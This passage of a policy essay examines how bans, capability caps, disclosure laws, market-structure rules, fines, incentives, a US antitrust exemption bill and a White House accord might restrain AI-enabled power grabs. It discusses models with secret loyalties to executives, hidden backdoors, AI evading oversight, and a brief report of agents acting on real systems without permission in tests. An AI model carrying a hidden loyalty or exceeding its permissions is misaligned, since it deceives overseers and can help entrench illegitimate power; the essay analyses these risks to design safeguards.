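The ban on manipulation comes closest to covering the Apex case. It applies to AI that uses purposefully deceptive techniques to distort a person's decision, when that person can no longer make an informed choice and significant harm results or is likely to. A regulator would have to show that the models deceived the council, that its members would otherwise have decided differently, and that someone was harmed or probably would be as a result. In the scenario, less advanced models could not find any trace of the favouritism,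 so the regulator would probably be unable to prove even the deception.

The main drawback of banning a use is losing its legitimate benefits, which is why the biometric ban has exceptions. Before police can use one, their member state must pass a law allowing the practice. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete everything they collected. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person. The ban is therefore closer to a licensing scheme, and its value depends on how often judges and authorities refuse permission.

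Ways of evading the EU AI Act's bans mostly rely on their wording. The predictive policing ban applies to assessments based "solely" on profiling or personality, so a police force might add one more input, such as an earlier arrest, and argue that the ban no longer applies. The ban on "real-time" biometric identification includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid it by waiting a few minutes. It does not cover a search of last week's footage, although the act regulates such searches in other ways. The biggest gap is the exemption for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would put an army of robots loyal to the head of state outside the act altogether. A government might also move a surveillance programme from the police to an intelligence agency, though the act should still apply to any system that the police share, because that system would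 not be used exclusively for national security.

Italy's decree on police use of facial recognition shows how the biometric exceptions work under political pressure. After the government drafted it, a Commission spokesperson said in late July 2026 that EU law clearly prohibits using AI to track people's daily movements in public places. A parliamentary committee then postponed its vote (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue*, 2026). The government approved an amended decree in early August (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). The amendments required vetting by both a prosecutor and a judge, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and strengthened the privacy authority, but left the basic scheme unchanged (Vinciguerra, *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, 2026). By 1 October Italy had switched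 the technology on (McConvey, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, 2026). The EU ban therefore led to some real safeguards without anyone paying a fine, but it did not stop Italy from using the technology in public places.

The formal enforcement record is very short. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the act's provisions on fines since 2 August 2025, but the rules for enforcing the prohibitions took effect only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found in May that member states were still designating enforcement authorities and had too little experience to judge whether the bans worked. The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules came in October and concerned incidents at AI laboratories rather than social scoring or policing, according to Euronews'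 *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Who enforces the rules also matters. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that a separate authority may supervise AI used in law enforcement. GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* adds that enforcement depends on member states giving these bodies enough resources. A government that wanted to misuse facial recognition could understaff its own supervisor, which would attract less attention than breaking the law.

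The list of banned uses is also hard to extend, because only new legislation can change Article 5. The European Commission's test for proposing an addition is whether a new practice undermines EU values or rights and other EU law leaves a gap. During the 2025 review, people suggested banning AI-generated personas for political messaging, which a group seeking to control information might well want to use, but the Commission decided that the suggestion did not meet the threshold. Legislators did add a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect in December 2026, but by then the harm was familiar and had identifiable victims. They might not have time to make a similar correction before a ruler becomes entrenched.

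### Capping what a model can do

A ban on use leaves the dangerous system in place and relies on catching whoever misuses it. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions target uses far more often than capabilities. They point out that a developer fixes a model's capabilities in training and that every product built on the model inherits them, so an inspector who looks at one product will miss much of what the model can do. A cap on capabilities would work earlier, by keeping the dangerous system from being built. This would also prevent abuse through exclusive access, such as a chief executive keeping a hacking system for personal use.

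The capabilities most useful for seizing power are also the ones customers pay for. Few people need a model that can design a nerve agent, so banning that capability would prevent little legitimate use. But planning a coup takes strategy, persuasion, research and software engineering, and a model that was bad at all of these would be bad at most office work. Limiting these capabilities for everyone would give up much of AI's economic value to remove a risk that comes from a handful of users.

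A narrower ban looks more promising. Nobody has a legitimate use for an AI system with a secret loyalty, so a law against building one would burden honest developers only with the expense of showing that they had not. The new EU ban on sexual deepfakes offers a model for drafting such a law. A supplier breaks the EU law if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if its design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier has not installed reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system to make such images. A legislature could copy this structure for military or government AI and hold the supplier responsible if the system would foreseeably carry out plainly illegal orders.

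Developers can evade capability limits by training in another country, which is one reason governments control chip exports. They can also release a weak model and strengthen it later. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Using a finished system inside the company counts as putting it into service, but a developer could claim the exemption by describing much of its internal use as research.

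### Making developers disclose

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but with only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has the strongest verification requirement of the three. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

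None of these duties forbids anyone from using AI to take power, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk shows that its drafters were focused on other dangers. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

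A chief executive who orders a model to subvert an election fits none of these descriptions. The executive is overseeing the model, and the model is not evading its developer's control, since its orders come from the head of the developer. A secretly loyal model could stay within the law's definition of safety for years. The law would cover the use of AI-designed pathogens in a coup, but not the coup itself.

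Disclosure can still help indirectly, since both secret loyalties and exclusive access depend on concealment. An engineer ordered to hide a loyalty in a model is more likely to speak up if the law protects them, although this protection will help less as AI replaces engineers. An auditor with good access might notice that six people can use a model nobody else knows about, but the audit would need to cover who has access to which models. If a company's safety framework leaves out power concentration, the auditor has little reason to check.

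Incident reporting has related gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a harm on the grounds that it would be irreversible. These gaps are tolerable for many accidents but much worse for a gradual power grab, which may consist of small steps that matter only together and become permanent before any of them looks serious.

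Companies sometimes publish embarrassing material. In July 2026, two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute each described AI agents that had acted against real systems and people without permission during tests. But the embarrassment in those cases came from a model's behavior, whereas an executive who is misusing a model has a personal reason to keep the report from being written.

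Disclosure costs less than a ban because the product stays on the market, but it takes staff time and can reveal weaknesses to attackers. Companies usually evade disclosure rules by writing a framework so vague that nothing breaches it. They can also do only the minimum that each market's law requires. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that this is easier with AI than it was with data protection. Firms had to rebuild their data systems to satisfy European privacy law and then had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Frontier models may be an exception if regulators require changes to the model itself.

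Disclosure is most useful to a regulator that can check the answers and act on them. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found that almost every body that evaluates AI lacked the power to act on its findings. The EU is better placed because, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluating them had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

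### When the measure stops tracking the danger

A regulator cannot measure the danger of a power grab directly, so a law has to rely on a measurable proxy. SB 53 uses the amount of computation, and counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. This was a reasonable choice when more computation reliably meant a more capable model. A developer knows its computing budget before training starts, and that number is much harder to dispute than whether a model has a "dangerous capability".

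The link between compute and capability weakens as developers learn to achieve the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, so equally capable models would fall below a fixed threshold.

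This has already happened, at least partly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The definition no longer identifies the models it was meant to, although a large developer may still owe other duties under the law.

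To match a sixfold annual gain, California's legislature would have to divide the threshold by six every year, and the law would soon cover universities and small firms whose models were no longer remarkable. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so its definition moves with the frontier without new legislation. But a model can fall outside that definition when others overtake it and still be just as useful to a plotter, particularly if the plotter's targets have no better defences than before.

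Revenue is an even worse proxy for this risk. RAISE applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, which is a sensible way to spare start-ups, but a company that keeps its best model to itself earns no sales revenue from it. A well-funded laboratory with no products could have the strongest AI in the world and fall outside the law because it chose to keep access exclusive.

Better proxies would more closely track the ways people could gain power. For instance, a rule could apply once a company uses a model internally that is well ahead of anything it sells, or once fewer than some number of people can use that model without safeguards. These triggers are harder to measure than computing power, and companies could manipulate them. A chief executive could meet the minimum number of users by giving access to a hundred loyal employees. It would make sense to combine several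 triggers, so that a company could escape the rule only by avoiding all of them, and to let a regulator update them without a new statute.

### Limiting market structure

Structural rules restrict what one company may own or control, regardless of its intentions. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) begins its case for such rules by dividing the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nearly all applications depend on a few large companies in the layers below, even though the constant arrival of new applications makes that layer look competitive. ChatGPT, for example, ran on an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

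A company that controls one of these lower layers can raise prices, favour its own products, copy its customers' ideas or make it hard for them to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman also see a danger to democracy, because the same few companies gain influence over what people read and, through their wealth, over politicians. This resembles the economic route to power, in which a government comes to depend on a company so heavily that it can no longer refuse the company's demands.

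They argue for rules in advance over antitrust cases after the fact. Antitrust enforcement has to wait for misconduct, and a company can use the delay to entrench itself in both the economy and politics. They reject the usual objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the industry's structure stays the same even as the models change quickly, and that the harms of concentration don't depend on which model is currently best. That structure has been fairly stable since they wrote, with the same three American companies still leading in cloud computing.

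Many of Narechania and Sitaraman's tools come from the law on railways, telephone networks and other utilities. Structural separation would stop a company from operating in two layers, so a cloud provider could not own a model developer that competes with its customers. Non-discrimination rules would make the company serve rivals on equal terms, and interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch. Governments could also build a public alternative, such as a state-owned computing service. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-source models will be enough on their own, since people who download a free model still need chips and a cloud to run it on.

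Of these, separation and equal access seem the most useful against abuse of power. A separation rule would have kept Apex from both sitting on the council and advising it. Equal access would make it harder for a company's executives to keep a decisive advantage to themselves, at least if the rule covered unreleased models. Ordinary utility law may not cover those models, because it governs the terms on which a company sells a service, not its decision to withhold one.

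Structural rules are wasteful where size brings efficiency. Training a frontier model is expensive, and several smaller companies might each repeat work that one could do once. Having more frontier developers also means more organisations with dangerous capabilities and more pressure to race. Companies can evade the rules through long-term contracts that work like ownership, or by hiring the staff and licensing the technology of a rival they are not allowed to buy. The rules also don't restrain a head of state, and a government may find five small suppliers easier to intimidate than one large one.

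Limits on corporate power have political support in the United States. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a programme for the Democrats that starts with curbing the power of big technology companies. It cites polling in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans want stricter AI regulation. Its first measures concern data centres and include a minimum annual payment to host communities for each megawatt-hour of electricity. This would make large companies pay for more of the harm they cause, but it would raise the cost of computing power without changing who owns it.

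### Compliance costs as a barrier to entry

Rules meant to restrain large companies could also protect them from competition. Chakravorti warns in *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* that new AI regulation may inadvertently add to the market power of the companies already ahead. This could happen because much of the work of complying, such as hiring lawyers, writing a framework and paying an auditor, costs roughly the same whatever a company's size.

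Suppose complying with a rule costs $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, 1% at $500 million and 0.01% at $50 billion. The cost is negligible for the largest company, but the smallest may leave the market or sell itself to a larger one.

The objection is strongest against testing, reporting and audit duties that apply to everyone. RAISE largely avoids it by exempting developers below $500 million, though a company just under that threshold might then prefer to join a larger firm that already has a compliance department. The objection is much weaker against structural separation, which affects only companies large enough to own two layers. Narechania and Sitaraman add that regulation can help new entrants, because a small developer gains more from guaranteed cloud access on fair terms than it loses to paperwork.

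The $5 million is only an illustration, and the size of the effect in AI would have to be measured. In the meantime, a legislature can reduce the danger by basing a company's duties on how much power it holds, as EU competition law does.

### What the penalties amount to

Maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in the American states. A violation of Article 5 can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives this maximum for the new ban on sexual deepfakes. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, according to Stan. RAISE allows at most $1 million for a first violation. The table treats a dollar and a euro as equal.

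| Annual turnover | RAISE, first violation | EU, general-purpose model rules | EU, prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 million (0.2%) | 15 million (3%) | 35 million (7%) |
| 5 billion | 1 million (0.02%) | 150 million (3%) | 350 million (7%) |
| 50 billion | 1 million (0.002%) | 1.5 billion (3%) | 3.5 billion (7%) |

The maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act equals about 17 hours of sales for a company at the revenue where the act begins to apply, but only about ten minutes of sales for a company with revenue of $50 billion, because the maximum doesn't grow with revenue. The EU's maximum is 7 per cent of turnover, which is nearly 26 days of sales for any company with turnover above €500 million.

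The two extremes punish different conduct, however. RAISE penalizes developers for failing to publish or report information, while Article 5 penalizes practices the EU considers unacceptable in themselves, so a higher maximum is expected. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are a fairer comparison with RAISE because both govern how developers manage and report risk. The EU maximum is still 15 times as high for a company with 500 million in revenue, and 1,500 times as high for one with 50 billion. American fines can add up over several violations, but a company with $50 billion in revenue would need 1,500 violations at $1 million each to reach the EU figure.

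Even the EU maximum may be too small. If the chance of being penalized is 0.2, as in the earlier worked example, a fine of 7% of annual turnover has an expected cost of 1.4% of turnover. Without any reward for compliance, a company would therefore profit from a violation whenever the gain plus the saved cost of complying exceeded that amount, which is €700 million for the company with €50 billion in turnover. A large firm might make this much by illegally manipulating its customers, and control of a government would be worth far more.

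Raising the chance of detection is probably a better investment than raising penalties, because the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. A few hundred more evaluators would cost very little compared with a €3.5 billion fine.

Restricting market access may also deter a company more than a fine does. A company that earns 20% of its revenue in the EU would lose almost seven times as much in sales from a year's exclusion as it would pay under the maximum fine of 3% of turnover. The threat is less credible once hospitals and ministries depend on the company's models, because exclusion would hurt them too.

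Fines on companies may also fall on the wrong people. If a chief executive arranges the abuse, shareholders pay the 7% while the executive gets the power. A penalty aimed at the executive, such as a ban on running any AI company or a prison sentence, would make the person who gains from the abuse bear the loss too. Fines based on turnover don't work for public bodies such as police forces, which have none, and the AI Act leaves each member state to decide how far its own authorities can be fined. Limits on a government's use of AI therefore have to rest mostly on courts and legislatures.

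### Why limits may only buy time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) considers how people might lose control of the economy, culture and the state without anyone plotting it, because AI does more and more of the work. Possible remedies include mandatory human oversight of important decisions, limits on AI autonomy, bans on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps.

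The reason given is that such limits give up something valuable, and people gain more from getting around a rule when it makes them give up more. A company that must have a human approve every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. It may obey at first, but later have the human approve everything in two seconds. In the compliance condition, the cost of complying keeps rising as AI improves. If that cost rose from 10 to 60 in the worked example and everything else stayed the same, the smallest penalty that works would rise from 450 to 700.

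Competition between countries makes this worse. A country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't, until the strongest economies are those whose people have lost the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that asking the state to restrain AI companies can shift the problem without solving it. If a government taxes automated firms and distributes the money, citizens become more dependent on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

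This is a strong argument against relying on broad limits for decades, but a much weaker one against narrow bans on abuse. A company loses a great deal if it cannot automate its decisions, but almost nothing if it cannot hide a loyalty in its models, so competition gives it little reason to break a ban on hidden loyalties. The people who want to break that ban are those who want the power a hidden loyalty would give them, and there are far fewer of them to watch. Broad limits can still be worthwhile to gain time, as Kulveit and colleagues accept, if governments use that time to build institutions that will still work when the limits fail.

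## Choosing incentives that do not strengthen the firms they are meant to restrain

Broad limits on AI become less effective as the burden of obeying them grows, and a reward can offset some of that burden. But rewards such as money, access and legal exemptions are also useful to anyone seeking power. A government that gives an AI developer a large defence contract in return for accepting audits makes the developer stronger, whereas paying a factory to install filters does not make it better at polluting. The developer gains revenue, experience inside the armed forces, and officials who rely on its systems, all of which would help its leaders if they later tried to override the government.

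Extending the earlier worked example shows how a reward can backfire. Complying still costs 10, and the other numbers are again illustrative.

| Situation | Reward | Gain from abuse | Chance of a penalty | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | 450 |
| Larger reward, company no stronger | 40 | 100 | 0.2 | 350 |
| Larger reward makes the company stronger | 40 | 130 | 0.2 | 500 |
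| Officials also come to depend on the company | 40 | 130 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Reward makes the company stronger but buys inspection | 40 | 130 | 0.4 | 250 |

Doubling the reward lowers the necessary penalty from 450 to 350 if the company gets no stronger. If the larger reward also adds 30 to the gain from abuse, because a bigger company could exploit the same opportunity more fully, the necessary penalty rises to 500, and the government has made abuse harder to deter. With the chance of a penalty fixed, a reward helps only when it adds less to the gain from abuse than it is worth to the company. A reward given in exchange for inspection can help even when it adds more than that, because inspection can raise the chance of a penalty. If inspectors raise that chance to 0.4, a penalty of 250 is enough, even though the company is stronger.

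### What each incentive offers and how it ends

| Incentive | What the company gets | Condition | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Revenue and a prominent customer | Safety terms in the contract | The agency terminates or does not renew it, or bars the company from bidding |
| Subsidy | Money or computing time | Spending it on agreed safety work | The government stops paying or reclaims the money |
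| Lighter procedure for signatories of a code | A simpler way to show that it obeys the law | Following the code | The regulator asks for full proof again |
| Safe harbour | A defence against certain lawsuits | Meeting a recognised standard | The defence fails in court if the company fell short |
| Antitrust relief | Freedom to cooperate with rivals | Cooperating only for safety | Officials withdraw their assurance or go to court |
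| Public recognition | A better reputation | Meeting published criteria | Whoever gave the recognition publicly withdraws it |

Contracts are the most natural incentive to offer in return for inspection, because a customer can insist on examining what it buys. A defence ministry could require a supplier to let outsiders test its models for secret loyalties and to record who can use its strongest model without safeguards. An American executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, used contract terms for a different purpose, telling agencies to require that the language models they buy meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking those terms pays the cost of removing its model. A defence ministry could attach the same penalty to a clause against secret loyalties.

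An agency's leverage over a company depends on how much the company needs the agency's contract. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue would accept almost any inspection to keep a contract worth $1 billion a year, but the same contract is only 2% of sales for a company with $50 billion. Contracts therefore restrain weaker companies best. An agency also loses leverage if it would need two years to move its systems to another supplier, because it cannot credibly threaten to leave. This is one reason to buy from several suppliers.

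The European Union offers simpler paperwork to AI developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, while other developers must show this by other means. The European Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This incentive adds little to a company's power, because it brings neither money nor customers. It is also fairly weak. When the code came out in July 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though both still had to obey the act. The larger drawback is that the code does not name power concentration among its specified risks, so a company can get the simpler paperwork without examining that risk closely.

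A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it meets a standard. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. A business whose security programme follows a recognised framework has a defence if people sue it after a data breach for failing to take reasonable precautions. An advantage of this approach is that no official has to revoke the protection. The business must prove in court that it qualified, and the defence fails if its programme existed only on paper.

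The same design would do less against abuse of power. Liability works when an injured person can sue, but a chief executive who quietly gains influence over a ministry may cause no injury that a court would recognise. Developers would be protected from ordinary claims over faulty products, and the public would get little restraint in return. Protecting the people who check developers looks more promising. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. This makes abuse easier to detect without giving the developer anything.

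Public recognition costs governments almost nothing, and companies cannot spend it directly. But it can help them win customers, including governments, so no company should be able to award itself a safety badge.

### What customers will pay for

Markets also reward safety without state help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* works out how much they do so when one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Its example is travel agencies that use the model as a customer service chatbot. The model lowers their costs, but each mistake, such as wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, loses the agency money or harms its reputation.

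The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much further training to pay for, and finally chooses how much to sell. The level of safety that a business aims for is

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is how much accidents add to the business's costs, A is how strongly its profit depends on those costs, λ is the price of one unit of safety training, and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. The business pays only for safety that the provider's training has not already achieved.

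Competition makes A larger than it would be if the businesses maximised their joint profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. It counts all of those sales as a gain, although much of that gain is a loss to other agencies. Competing businesses therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. How much more depends on the market. If β is 1 and the businesses' products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that two competitors aim for about 15% more safety than the industry's optimum, and five competitors for about 53% more.

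More competition does not always mean more safety, however. Each new competitor lowers the other firms' sales and profits, and A falls with them. With the same numbers, each of five competitors aims for about 17% less safety than each of two. The gap between that level and the industry's optimum still widens, because the optimum falls even faster. A regulator may have good reasons to break up a market to disperse power, but it should not assume that doing so will make the products safer.

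The provider may invest too little in safety training. The training helps every customer, but the provider bargains with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. Customers would be willing to pay jointly for more training, but they can't because each negotiates separately.

In the model, subsidising the provider often does not increase safety. As long as its customers are still paying for their own safety training, they respond to a safer AI model by doing less themselves, and the total stays the same. The provider receives public money and its customers spend less. Subsidising the customers does raise the total in that situation. A subsidy to the provider works only once the provider already does so much that its customers have stopped investing, which is more likely when it has many customers. This is useful for a government worried about the provider's power, because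 the more effective subsidy is often the one that goes to the smaller companies.

Audits compare well with subsidies here. A moderate minimum standard can even raise the industry's combined profit, because it makes the provider do work that its customers wanted but could not jointly buy. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market or persuade businesses not to use AI at all. These conclusions depend on the assumptions that enforcement is perfect and that the provider's customers are all alike. The analysis covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

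A developer can invest in safety and still use its power without restraint. A model with a secret loyalty to its developer's chief executive could be polite, accurate and free of accidents, and the travel agencies would have no complaint. The harm would fall on citizens who are not party to the contract. In the formula, b would be zero for this kind of harm, so k would be zero as well, however competitive the market. Customers therefore cannot replace the regulator in this case. A subsidy would not help either, because lowering λ, the price of safety training, has no effect on a business that does not want any. Public money meant to encourage restraint has to fund it specifically, for example by paying independent teams to look for hidden loyalties. The UK's AI Security Institute already funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with more than £15 million.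 Grants of this kind build expertise that developers do not control.

### An antitrust exemption for safety cooperation

Competing developers could make AI safer by warning one another about attacks or by agreeing to delay a dangerous release. Antitrust law makes both risky, since it is normally meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, employees of leading developers often say that their companies' lawyers block cooperation for this reason. The legal position became less clear in late 2024, when American antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming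 paying subscribers.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 to remove this obstacle. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) emphasises distillation attacks, in which a foreign rival copies a model by training another one on its answers. The bill's supporters include Google and Health-ISAC, which shares security warnings among health organisations. Health-ISAC argues that removing antitrust barriers to sharing information about AI threats would help protect public health and patient safety (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

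The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) exempts two activities by organisations: exchanging information or help about listed security risks, and agreeing to delay or limit the release, use, development or testing of AI to reduce those risks. The listed risks include theft by hostile states, weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes oversight. Security must be the exclusive purpose of either activity, though the bill's definition of "exclusive" allows an insubstantial part to serve other purposes.

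Sharing information raises few concerns about power. The bill does not let companies use it to fix prices, divide up markets, boycott others or exchange cost data. A company that receives information must use it for security and have internal controls against other uses. Developers could use this part of the bill to compare methods of finding backdoors, which might also help them detect secret loyalties.

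The part on coordinated delay is much looser:

- The companies need only send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before they begin. They do not have to wait for approval.
- The public cannot see the notice, and officials may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction.
- The explicit ban on price-fixing and market division applies to information sharing but not to agreements on delay.
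- The exemption has no expiry date.

Suppose the two leading developers each have a new model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. They notify the Justice Department and agree to keep both models from the public for a year. The delay might well prevent some attacks. But the bill does not require the companies to stop using the models themselves, so for a year their executives would have capabilities that nobody else could buy. The agreement would create the danger of exclusive access, and the companies would have a legal defence for making it.

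The bill contains some protection. A company that relies on the exemption must prove its good faith and exclusive purpose in court, and a plan to use the delay for its own advantage should fail that test. The attorney general can also seek an injunction by showing that an agreement is likely to increase security risks overall. However, the growing power of the companies involved is not one of the listed risks, so it would not be grounds for an injunction. Customers and smaller rivals can still sue over agreements that the exemption does not cover, but they may never learn of a secret one.

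Critics think the companies want the exemption for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". The Trump administration has described the companies' wish for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). These are claims about motive, and they don't show that a delay would be useless. A company can sincerely fear its next model and also welcome a year without competition. This is a problem for the bill, which requires a court to separate the two motives after the event.

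Guidance from the antitrust agencies is the main alternative to an antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer among a group of antitrust experts was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. The experts are anonymous and the Chamber is a business lobby, though a business lobby's panel might be expected to favor an exemption for business.

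A letter is better structured to restrain power. Companies have to describe their plan and get an answer before they can rely on it, and the department can change its mind if the facts change. The department could also withhold its assurance unless the companies restrict their own use of a delayed model. But a letter does not stop private lawsuits, so cautious company lawyers might still say no. One of the Chamber's experts also doubted that today's agencies would handle the task well. Congress could sensibly compromise by passing the bill's provisions on sharing information and leaving agreements on delay to case-by-case letters. If it wants a statutory exemption for delay, it could at least require advance approval, a public summary, and limits on internal use.

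### The White House accord as a bargain

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence offers companies a different benefit, freedom from new federal rules. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to have four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team that checks whether the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

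The accord had no dates until early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet every December deadline before its auditor has looked at a model. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

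The signatories gain from the accord in several ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation the official response to a series of AI safety failures. The companies also received the president's praise, which may reassure customers and investors. Nvidia's chief executive said at the signing, "Safety is how trust is earned." TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) pairs the accord with support for more data centers, which the industry also wants, but a company would not lose that support under the accord for breaking a promise. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures may one day become law, so six large companies could end up drafting rules for competitors that had no part in those meetings.

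The obvious weakness is enforcement. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump calls it "morally binding". The compliance condition assumes that a company that breaks a rule loses its reward, but under the accord it would keep the reward either way. The reward then appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out:

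R − C ≥ R + G − pF, which is the same as pF ≥ G + C

If there is no penalty, the left side of the second inequality is zero, so no reward, however large, can make compliance worthwhile. A company would keep its promises only if it wanted to anyway or feared some consequence outside the accord.

Such consequences exist. A missed deadline would be easy for journalists to spot and would strengthen the case for legislation. The threat of legislation is weak for now, because Trump has resisted calls for new AI rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. California can impose a firmer sanction under state law by fining a large developer that breaches its own published safety framework. A company could make its promises under the accord enforceable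 by copying them into that framework, and a refusal to do so would be informative.

The accord's internal controls are also aimed at other dangers, namely cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. They do not require an auditor to check whether the chief executive has exclusive use of a stronger model. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they will have. Still, the external auditor is well suited to restraining executives, because an auditor who reports to independent directors can bypass the chief executive. The companies could extend the audit to cover secret loyalties and internal access without changing anything else in the structure.

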